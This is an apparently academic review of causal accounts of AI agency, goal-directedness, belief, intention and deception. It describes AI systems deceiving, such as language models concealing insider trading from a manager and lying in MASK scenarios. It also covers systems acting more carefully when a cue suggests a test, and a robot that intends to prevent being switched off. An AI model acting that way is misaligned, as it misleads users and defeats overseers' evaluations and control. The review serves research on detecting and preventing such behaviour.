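Algorithm 1 tests every ordered pair of variables. It varies the first while holding all the others fixed, and draws an arrow if the second responds. The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 pairs to test. The algorithm then runs the cutting experiments to find which arrows between mechanisms are terminal. An arrow is terminal if the second mechanism still responds to the first when the first mechanism's variable can't affect anything downstream, but stops responding when its own variable can't affect anything downstream. In the example, the arrow from the cheese parameter to the mouse's decision rule is terminal and the arrow from the ice parameter is not.

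Algorithm 2 labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. Algorithm 3 starts from these labels and derives the arrows between mechanisms, using Koller and Milch's test for which rules an agent needs to know in order to choose well.

The first two algorithms together recover the true game if five assumptions hold:

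1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents.
2. Agents choose the best response in every situation, whatever the experimenter has changed.
3. An agent that is indifferent between two rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

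Real experiments will rarely satisfy the second and fifth assumptions exactly. Under weaker conditions Algorithm 2 still finds the decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions.

Algorithm 2 makes errors when the first assumption fails. If a human and a robot assistant share one utility, it merges them into a single agent. It can also miss an agent. Suppose a worker's effort affects only the employer's profit, and the employer sets the worker's pay without seeing the effort. The worker could gain only by being known as someone who works hard, and the assumptions rule out that strategy, so the algorithm treats the worker as part of nature.

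The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes the utility. Some reinforcement learning systems (which learn from rewards) consist of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their rewards. The algorithms find two agents when the model includes all the variables, because the actor aims to act on the critic's predictions and the critic aims to make them accurate. A coarser model contains one agent that pursues reward.

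These choices can matter for safety. For example, a recommender system might maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. If the developers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which the game graph alone doesn't show.

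### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the new wiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would generally produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The policy it produces generally doesn't, because it doesn't change after training stops.

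One objection is that this makes agency depend on where the observer draws a boundary. A rock that rolled into a pipe is not an agent wherever we draw the boundary, but an identical rock that a plumber picked for its size becomes part of one if we include the plumber. Kenton and colleagues accept this dependence and regard it as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This reply is reasonable for explanation, because the plumber does explain why the rock fits, but it is less helpful for predicting what a frozen policy will do in a new environment. Retraining would show what the training process selects for, but the frozen policy may have learned something else that happened to earn the same reward.

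Language models that adapt within their context are harder to classify. Suppose a model controls the water level in a simulated tank with two commands, and an experimenter secretly swaps their effects. After a few readings that move the wrong way, the model reverses how it uses the commands, although its weights are fixed. Its policy has adapted to the change in what its actions do if we define the policy as the way it picks commands in this run, but not if we define it as the entire mapping from text to commands, which already covered such readings.

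The second reading seems fairer. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people would usually adapt if told about a change, and this doesn't require their capacity to learn to change. On this reading, the model passes the test for changes it can detect from its context, provided it also passes the cutting experiments. If it kept issuing the "correct" command after seeing that neither command had any effect, it would be following a pattern in the text rather than acting to influence the water level.

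However, the same reading also counts a thermostat as an agent if it has a sensor that detects whether the device heats or cools. The language model can cope with far more kinds of change, but the definition only classifies systems as agents or non-agents, so it doesn't capture this difference of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes the related criticism that *Discovering Agents* never specifies what makes a variable a mechanism. One can therefore represent the position of the cheese as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, and the algorithms then find no agent, although the mouse and its world are the same.

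### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes or no with a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

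The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D is what the system observes before a decision, n_D is the number of options, and E_π is the average over what happens under the actual policy. The predictions π′ come from a set that contains, for each possible level of expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it. The set therefore includes policies that achieve the goal poorly as well as policies that achieve it well. For a single decision, such a policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses completely at random, and it chooses the best option more reliably as β increases.

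Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right, each equally likely, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Utility is 1 with cheese and −1 without. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

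A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change MEG, and a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect.

MEG and the causal test in *Discovering Agents* can give different results for a clockwork mouse that always rolls right. On the ice, where the cheese is usually on the right, the toy does exactly what an optimal mouse would do and gets a MEG score of 0.69. It fails the causal test because it still rolls right when somebody moves the cheese. When the cheese is equally often on either side, the toy's MEG score is 0. MEG therefore detects the difference between the toy and an optimal mouse only if circumstances vary during data collection. MacDermott and colleagues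 describe this dependence on the observed conditions as the main drawback of their measure, and suggest that computing it under interventions may help.

If the goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG for both the true reward and the best utility function found by such a search in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. When policies acted at random 10% of the time, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At 50%, the values were 0.20 and 2.9. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The search still gave about 35, because the policy always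 headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it were pursuing a narrower goal.

The search must be restricted to certain goals, because any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards performing its own actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

### Unused ability in language models

A system may also pursue a goal wholeheartedly and fail. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how much of its relevant ability a model uses on the goal it has been given. Their measure is

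GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of ability − random return),

where each return is an average. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model measured a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated which towers it would choose with errors of that size. In an invented example, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm, its score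 is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

In another task the model is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third task it also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the intended one and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia passage. The last task combines measuring, planning and building. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks.

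Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then didn't take them. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, higher than any block could be, and its tower was not the best one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, and the remaining gap was too small to be certain of. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers on request, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan them.

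Longer conversations could have caused the drop, since models often do worse with more text in their context. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Models also kept roughly the same ranking across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of each model.

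The interpretation still requires assumptions. Subtasks measure a model's ability only if the model uses more of that ability on them than on the whole task. A low score may also reflect another goal that the model acquired in training, such as keeping answers short. Everitt and colleagues tested models in only one kind of environment, in March and April 2025. They left out models trained to reason at length, which often made up the environment's responses.

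*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats ability as a confounder, because a model that fails consistently may lack the skill rather than the goal. The researchers first tested an agent's capabilities, then altered its environment and gave it tasks with several goals. Changes that kept the difficulty the same did not disrupt its behaviour, as one would expect if it was pursuing the goal, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals did affect it. Researchers could easily miss this combination in an environment that never changed.

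### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In some of their examples, the goal is either impossible to reach or impossible to avoid reaching. If there is no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches for it. A stone can't move, so it always does the best it can. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every policy is optimal.

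A defender can answer these cases fairly easily. MEG is 0 in all three because no choice affects the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a set of variables provides, so a score of 0 leaves open whether the mouse likes cheese, which an experimenter can test by putting some in the room.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, food in general or something yellow. Experiments can separate any two of these goals if the two lead to different behaviour in a situation we can create. For example, a block of yellow wax would help test whether the mouse wants something yellow. But there is always a more detailed description that the experiments so far have not ruled out, so they narrow down the goal without identifying it completely. The same is true of most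 scientific hypotheses, but it is a bigger problem here if nobody can safely create the situation that would separate two goals, as may be the case with a powerful AI system.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that react to each other. They argue that single-agent diagrams misrepresent such cases and that game-theoretic models of them quickly become too large to solve. The size of these models limits what researchers can compute in practice, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent. Causal games can at least represent the situation.

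Looking inside the system may not avoid these difficulties. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call a policy goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in few situations. They try to detect this property from a model's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems may realise the same goal in different ways. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. That classifier did no better than chance.

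This experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion. It tested raw weights rather than activations, and sorting points into two classes is a minimal example of a goal. Anyone could also tell which task a network had learned by giving it some inputs. If networks with different weights share a goal, that is a reason to look for the goal in their behavior under intervention, where they should agree.

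Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful as heuristics if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents. But researchers would still have to decide which behaviour in the simulation counts as persistence towards a goal, and that decision raises the same questions about granularity.

Their strongest conclusion is that a measurement describes the relation between a system and a model of it. Kenton and colleagues similarly call the labels "decision" and "utility" dependent on a frame. Yet once researchers have agreed on the variables, the boundary of the system and the range of interventions, whether the mouse turns left is an empirical question. Physicists easily measure speed, which also depends on a frame of reference, but they have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another.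 Nobody has such rules for converting a verdict about agency from one choice of variables to another.

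## What is it, in causal terms, for a machine to believe, intend or deceive?

Once a system counts as an agent, the next questions are what it believes and what it intends. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Toni and colleagues defined belief and intention by how an agent's decisions would change under interventions, then used both to define deception. They started from a standard philosophical definition, on which to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. Their definitions refer only to behaviour, so a researcher can apply them without understanding a system's inner workings.

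### Belief in a war game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, explain the definitions with a game between an army and an enemy. The army is strong with 90% probability, and otherwise weak. It knows its own strength and either defends its position or retreats. The enemy sees what the army does but not how strong it is, and then decides whether to attack.

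The enemy gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The army gets 2 if there is no attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its strength, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. In one Nash equilibrium, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats. The army's payoffs are then:

| | Defends, no attack | Retreats, attack |
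|---|---|---|
| Strong army | 3 | 0 |
| Weak army | 2 | 1 |

Even a weak army does better by defending, so the enemy learns nothing about the army's strength from seeing it defend. The enemy therefore expects a payoff of 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking.

An agent responds to a proposition if it would act differently after observing that the proposition is true than after observing that it is false. The agent believes the proposition if it responds to it and acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true. Suppose a weak army defends its position against an enemy that cannot see how strong it is. If the enemy could see the army's strength, it would attack a weak army and leave a strong one alone. The enemy leaves this army alone, so it falsely believes that the army is strong.

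This test doesn't account for degrees of confidence. Suppose the enemy's payoff for failing to attack a weak army were −20. Holding back would then have an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and attacking 0.1, so the enemy would attack. Under the test, it would believe that the army was weak, even though it thought the army was 90% likely to be strong. Similarly, people insure their houses against fire even though they think a fire is unlikely. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to algorithms and uses the term "acceptance", meaning that a system acts as though something were true, whether or not it has a mental belief. "Acceptance" seems a better name than "belief" for what the test detects.

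### Intention and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) introduces its definition of intention with an example. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but destroying the car is not his reason for setting the fire. Under the paper's definition, an agent intends an outcome if some alternative to what it did would have been at least as good for the agent, had that alternative also produced the outcome.

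Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insurance pays 10 and the garage is worth 2 to Bob. Burning the garage gains him 8, and leaving it alone gains him 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would gain him 10, so he would no longer burn it. He therefore intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still gain him 0, so he would still burn it. He therefore doesn't intend to destroy the car.

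In general, let π be the policy that the agent follows and ρ an alternative from a set of reference policies. The agent intends the outcomes O if

E_π[U] ≤ E_ρ[U, with O as it would be under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. A single intended outcome can also be one member of such a set. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and no one of these would be enough to make her give. All three are intended. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, isn't, because her reasons for giving would be the same without it.

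This calculation uses the agent's own model of the world. In a much-discussed philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend this death, because in his model the pedestrian was someone else. An agent also intends the means to its goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and also intends to prevent anyone from switching it off first if that is necessary to succeed.

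*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) had already defined intention by a similar comparison. It separates intending to affect a variable from intending to bring about one of its values. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives. The intended value is the best one the agent considers possible, so if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death.

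Ward and colleagues object that the best possible value may be one that the agent can't influence. For example, a recommender system might be rewarded when a user watches its videos, and rewarded most when the user falls asleep with the app running. The system can't make anyone fall asleep, yet on the older definition it intends only the viewing that happens during sleep, not the viewing that its recommendations produce. Ward and colleagues avoid this by tying intentions to circumstances. When the user falls asleep, the viewing would have happened whatever the system did, so the system didn't intend it.

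Both definitions depend on the choice of alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values every school and clinic he supports at 1 and pays 1 in overheads. The first programme supports five schools and four clinics, for a total of 8, and the second supports two schools and five clinics, for a total of 6. Daniel chooses the first. If the second programme is among the alternatives, guaranteeing the five schools makes it worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than 8, but guaranteeing the four clinics makes it worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. So Daniel intends to support schools but not clinics, which seems wrong. If doing nothing is the only alternative, it is at least as good as the first programme only when both the schools and the clinics are guaranteed, so he intends to support both.

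What an agent intends also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If being hit and dying are separate variables, a person who diverts the trolley intends it to hit the man but doesn't intend him to die. If the model has only a variable for his death, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence on the model, but it means that two people who agree about everything that happened can still disagree about what someone intended.

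### The conditions for deception

One agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold: the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes the proposition, and the first doesn't believe it. In the war game, the weak army that defends meets all three.

1. *Intention.* Always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 to the army. The alternative is an honest policy of retreating when weak, worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the enemy were going to hold back regardless, the honest policy would be worth 3. The army therefore defends when weak in order to prevent an attack.
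2. *False belief.* The enemy acts as though it had seen that the army was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak.
3. *No shared belief.* The army doesn't believe that it is strong. It observes that it is weak, but the formal reason is that it defends in either case, so it doesn't respond to its own strength.

By the same reasoning, the army doesn't believe it is weak either. If the third condition required deceivers to believe the truth, this army wouldn't count as deceptive.

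Two cases show what the conditions exclude. If the army enjoys defending and doesn't care about attacks, it still always defends and the enemy still has a false belief, but the army isn't deceiving the enemy because that belief is a side effect. In the second case, a household robot with a broken rain sensor tells its owner that the day is dry, and the owner leaves without an umbrella because of what the robot said. The robot acts on the same false belief by hanging the washing outside, so it has made an error and hasn't deceived its owner.

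The conditions may also be too broad. Suppose a customer will buy a coat today only if there is a discount and the shop is about to close for good. The customer has misread a sign and thinks the shop is closing. The seller notices the mistake, says nothing and offers a discount to get the sale. All three conditions hold, although the seller did nothing to create the misunderstanding. Requiring that the seller cause the false belief doesn't exclude this case. Without the discount, the customer wouldn't buy whether or not the shop was closing, and so would have no belief about the closure by the behavioural test. The discount would therefore count as causing the belief. Distinguishing a seller who creates a false belief from one who exploits an existing one requires evidence of the customer's belief from some other decision.

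Sahbane and colleagues also used the definitions to train agents not to deceive. One method removes the arrow from the army's move to the enemy's decision during training, so that the army learns to do what suits its strength. The other checks each new policy against the three conditions and rejects it if it is deceptive. Both produced an honest army. In a second game, one agent advises another on which of three numbers to bet, and in 10% of cases the adviser would gain more from a wrong bet. The first method taught the adviser nothing useful, because influencing the bet was its only way to score. The second produced an adviser that always told the truth. A program can check every possible case in games this small, but probably not in a realistic one.

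### Early tests on language models

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would change its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close enough to meeting these conditions for the behavioural test to be informative.

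In one demonstration, a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, GPT-4 recommended aspirin instead, which suggests it had intended to get the user medical help. In another, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple".

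A third demonstration shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised the text but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named the explosive. In either case, the added sentence did more than fix an outcome. The demonstrations were also single conversations, with no statistics.

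Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, using sets of multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4. A model might have to advise a user with a headache, first before and then after the user had taken a painkiller. It scored a point if it chose a helpful answer the first time and a different helpful answer the second time. The smallest models scored lowest, and the largest, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus, had nearly perfect scores.

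The researchers also tested whether models intend unethical acts as means to an end. In one question, the user wants a better job and the only suitable one is their superior's, so the model can suggest spreading rumours about the superior. A model that intends this as a means should suggest it only when the goal requires it. No model followed this pattern consistently. Some Llama chat models usually chose the unethical option even when it was unnecessary, which on this test is evidence against intending it as a means, but the behaviour is still concerning.

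For belief, the same paper used a different definition, under which a model believes what it consistently says when asked. A model that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird should also have agreed that blackbirds have wings. Claude Instant 1.2 was the most accurate and most coherent model, and the others showed no clear trend. This tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, but not whether the model would act on them.

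### Does a model conceal something because that misleads?

Later work tries to separate deception from behaviour that only resembles it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't trying to influence what the owner thinks. A stick insect deceives predators in a still weaker sense, because it has no choice about looking like a stick.

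Other researchers count such cases as deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) deliberately leaves intention out of its definition, which requires that a signal produce a false belief and an action that benefits the signaller. A stick insect's camouflage meets this definition. The definition is useful for recording harm, since a user loses as much money to an unintended falsehood as to an intended one. It is less useful for predicting what a system will do when deception no longer benefits it.

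*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies something like the dog test to Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model plays Alpha, a trading system that has traded on inside information, and its manager, Amy, asks whether it had any. In one version Amy already knows, so a denial can't mislead her. Shkolnikov measured the probability each model gave to each answer before any sampling. With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was higher when Amy didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen.

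This is direct evidence that the listener's knowledge affects what these models prefer to say, but the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, and 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. A follow-up on the exact wording of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

Measuring preferences also avoids mistaking a false answer picked by chance for the one a model prefers, which is easy to do when looking only at outputs. In a separate test, the models answered factual questions about a log they had just read. They sometimes gave a false answer despite assigning the true one a higher probability, because the sampler picks at random. In cases where the sampler could pick the false answer, it did so about a fifth of the time.

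Shkolnikov then asked where the concealment strategy came from. Some prompts gave the model the goal of protecting its gains and a reason to conceal the tip. Others added an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that such experiments don't show that the model has a deceptive goal of its own, because the prompt or the training data could have supplied it.

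Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't include this requirement. On their account, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana", even though the researchers gave it that goal. This seems right for judging a single conversation, since an employee who lies on a manager's orders is still lying. Where a goal came from matters more for prediction, because a goal that came from the prompt may disappear when the prompt changes.

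### Beliefs that change no decision

People believe many things that make no difference to any choice they currently face. Under the behavioural test, they don't hold these beliefs, and the army in the war game has no belief about its own strength, even though it can see how strong it is.

One reply is to add another decision. If somebody offered the army a bet on its own strength, it would bet that it was weak. We can ask a language model directly, but the question becomes part of the text that the model processes and may create the state that it was meant to reveal. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they named options across the whole range. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model couldn't have made a different choice in each one. When the prompt specified the secret option, the models gave it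 about 99.9% of the probability, which shows that they could retain a choice that had already been made.

Smith and colleagues point out that asking a model what it believes also fails if the model is maintaining a lie. A researcher then has to infer the belief from what the model says in other contexts, and assume that the change of context hasn't changed the belief.

### Role-play

That assumption is doubtful because a prompt can change what a model believes or lead it to play a role. Smith and colleagues examined MASK, a benchmark that measures how readily models lie. One scenario casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security incident and has to answer the president's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that anything was wrong, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as in a piece of fiction, so it may have been writing a character's lies rather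 than lying itself.

Smith and colleagues tried to tell the two possibilities apart. When they told models to stop role-playing after a MASK scenario, the models almost always dropped the character. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think this prompt really changed Gemini's belief, in which case calling itself Qwen was an honest mistake. They add that a model may not consider how realistic a scenario is until somebody asks.

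Ward and colleagues' definition addresses part of this objection because it requires a particular target with a false belief. The president in the MASK scenario doesn't exist, and the researcher who wrote the prompt knows the facts, so one character deceives another without anyone deceiving the user. We still don't know whether the model would deceive a real person. Finding out requires varying the character's interests and the model's separately.

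Shkolnikov attempted this by telling the models that Alpha was fictional and that they would receive a score of their own. Their own score changed the preference for concealment by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, while Alpha's gains changed it by 1 point for Gemma and 3 for Qwen. The models therefore didn't simply adopt the character's goals. The result was exploratory, though, and the two kinds of reward weren't on a common scale.

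A more basic difficulty is that an action reveals a belief only if we know what the agent wants. Smith and colleagues note that we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, whereas a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. They suggest studying models that act through software tools, because an action can contradict what the model says. If a model says a file is safe to open but avoids opening it, its behaviour is better evidence of what it believes than another answer would be.

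### Does belief need an internal representation?

Some philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal structure that stands for what the agent believes, such as a sentence in a language of thought. On this view, no pattern of behaviour is enough for belief. A huge table of stored replies could in principle produce the same conversation as a person, but it seems odd to say that the table believes anything.

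Smith and colleagues take the opposite view, that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict its behaviour. They think an explicit representation may be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary. A chess program may regularly play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. It can find these moves through a general search of possible moves, without any component that represents discovered attacks. An opponent can still predict the program's play by expecting them.

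The causal definitions fit this second view, since they specify what a belief does and leave open how the system produces it. A representationalist can still use them to gather evidence. The disagreement matters in practice when behaviour can't settle what a system believes, as with the French translation, where GPT-4's answers were compatible with its having recognised the explosive from the start or only later. If recognition leaves a trace in the network's activations, a researcher could look for it in the first conversation, before anyone had named the explosive. If it leaves no consistent trace, as with the chess program's discovered attacks, reading the activations would not reveal it, even if the behavioural definition were right.

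## How can an agent's information about itself enter the model?

An agent's information about itself can enter a causal model in three ways. A fact about the agent's situation, such as whether somebody is testing it, can influence its decision. Other agents can respond to its policy, so its payoff depends on how it would choose as well as on what it does. And the agent's model of the world can include other agents who have models of that agent.

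### The agent's situation as a cause

In an invented example, an AI system is in a test or in deployment, each with a probability of 50%. It can't observe which, but it sees a cue, such as the style of a request, that matches the truth 90% of the time. The system always acts carefully if the cue indicates a test, and acts carefully 60% of the time otherwise. The graph is a chain:

situation → cue → decision → outcome

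Only the arrow from the cue to the decision is an information link. Setting the situation from outside gives

P(careful | do(test)) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

P(careful | do(deployment)) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64,

a difference of 32 points. Setting the cue instead moves careful behaviour from 60% to 100%, a difference of 40 points. The first effect is smaller because changing the situation changes the probability of a test cue by only 80 points, and 0.8 × 40 = 32.

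The 32 points measure how far test results overstate the system's carefulness in deployment, which is what an evaluator most needs to know. The 40 points measure how strongly the system's decision rule responds to the cue. Suppose the testers make their tests so realistic that the cue is right only half the time. The system then acts carefully 80% of the time in both situations, so the overstatement falls from 32 points to zero, but the response to the cue is still 40 points. The system behaves consistently only because it can't distinguish the two situations, and a more reliable cue would bring the difference back.

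A third experiment checks the graph. The tester holds the cue fixed and changes the situation, and the system's behaviour should stay the same. If it changes, the system must be picking up some other sign of a test, such as the length of the conversation.

In this example a coin toss decides the situation, so nothing confounds the comparison. Real tests often contain more dangerous requests than ordinary use does, and a system might act more carefully because of those requests. To measure the effect of the situation alone, the tester would have to use the same requests in both situations.

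*From Imitation to Introspection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines situational awareness so that the agent's situation is a direct cause of its decision and includes nothing that descends from that decision. Without this exclusion, the situation could include whether the developers will shut the system down for what it is about to do. The decision and the shutdown would then depend on each other, so one couldn't work out either first.

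The system can still take the threat of a shutdown into account. The developers' rule for shutting systems down and the system's expectations about that rule both exist before the decision, so both can be causes of it, whereas the shutdown itself can only be an effect. Chen and colleagues also count an agent's impact on the world as part of its situation. This fits their restriction if "impact" means the effects of earlier actions, or the effects that various actions would have, but not if it means the result of the present decision. When an agent acts repeatedly, the modeller needs a separate situation variable for each step, because a decision at one step can change the situation at the next.

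An internal state, such as the system's uncertainty about an answer, can be a cause in the same way. A report of that state is introspective only if the state helps to cause the report.

### When others respond to the policy

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if they predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box.

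MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, model the problem by making the agent's decision rule a variable. Leaving out the predictor's own mechanism, the graph has two paths to the payoff:

decision rule → decision → payoff

decision rule → prediction → payoff

An intervention on the rule can affect both the decision and the prediction. A rule of taking one box has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A rule of taking both has an expected payoff of $1,000 plus 1% of $1,000,000, or $11,000. An intervention on the decision cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so it can't affect the prediction. Taking both boxes is then worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the probability that the opaque box is full.

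The two interventions can favour different choices even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. With accuracy p, the one-box rule is better if p × 1,000,000 is more than (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is true for any p above 50.05%.

Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is over which of them an agent should use when it decides. Decision theorists have three main answers:

- *Causal decision theory* compares E[U | do(D = d), observations], the expected utility of each action if something outside the system had set it. It recommends taking both boxes.
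- *Evidential decision theory* compares E[U | D = d, observations], the expected utility given the news that one has chosen the action. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the theory recommends one box.
- *Functional decision theory* compares E[U | do(rule = r)], the expected utility of each decision rule, without conditioning on what the agent has observed. It also recommends one box.

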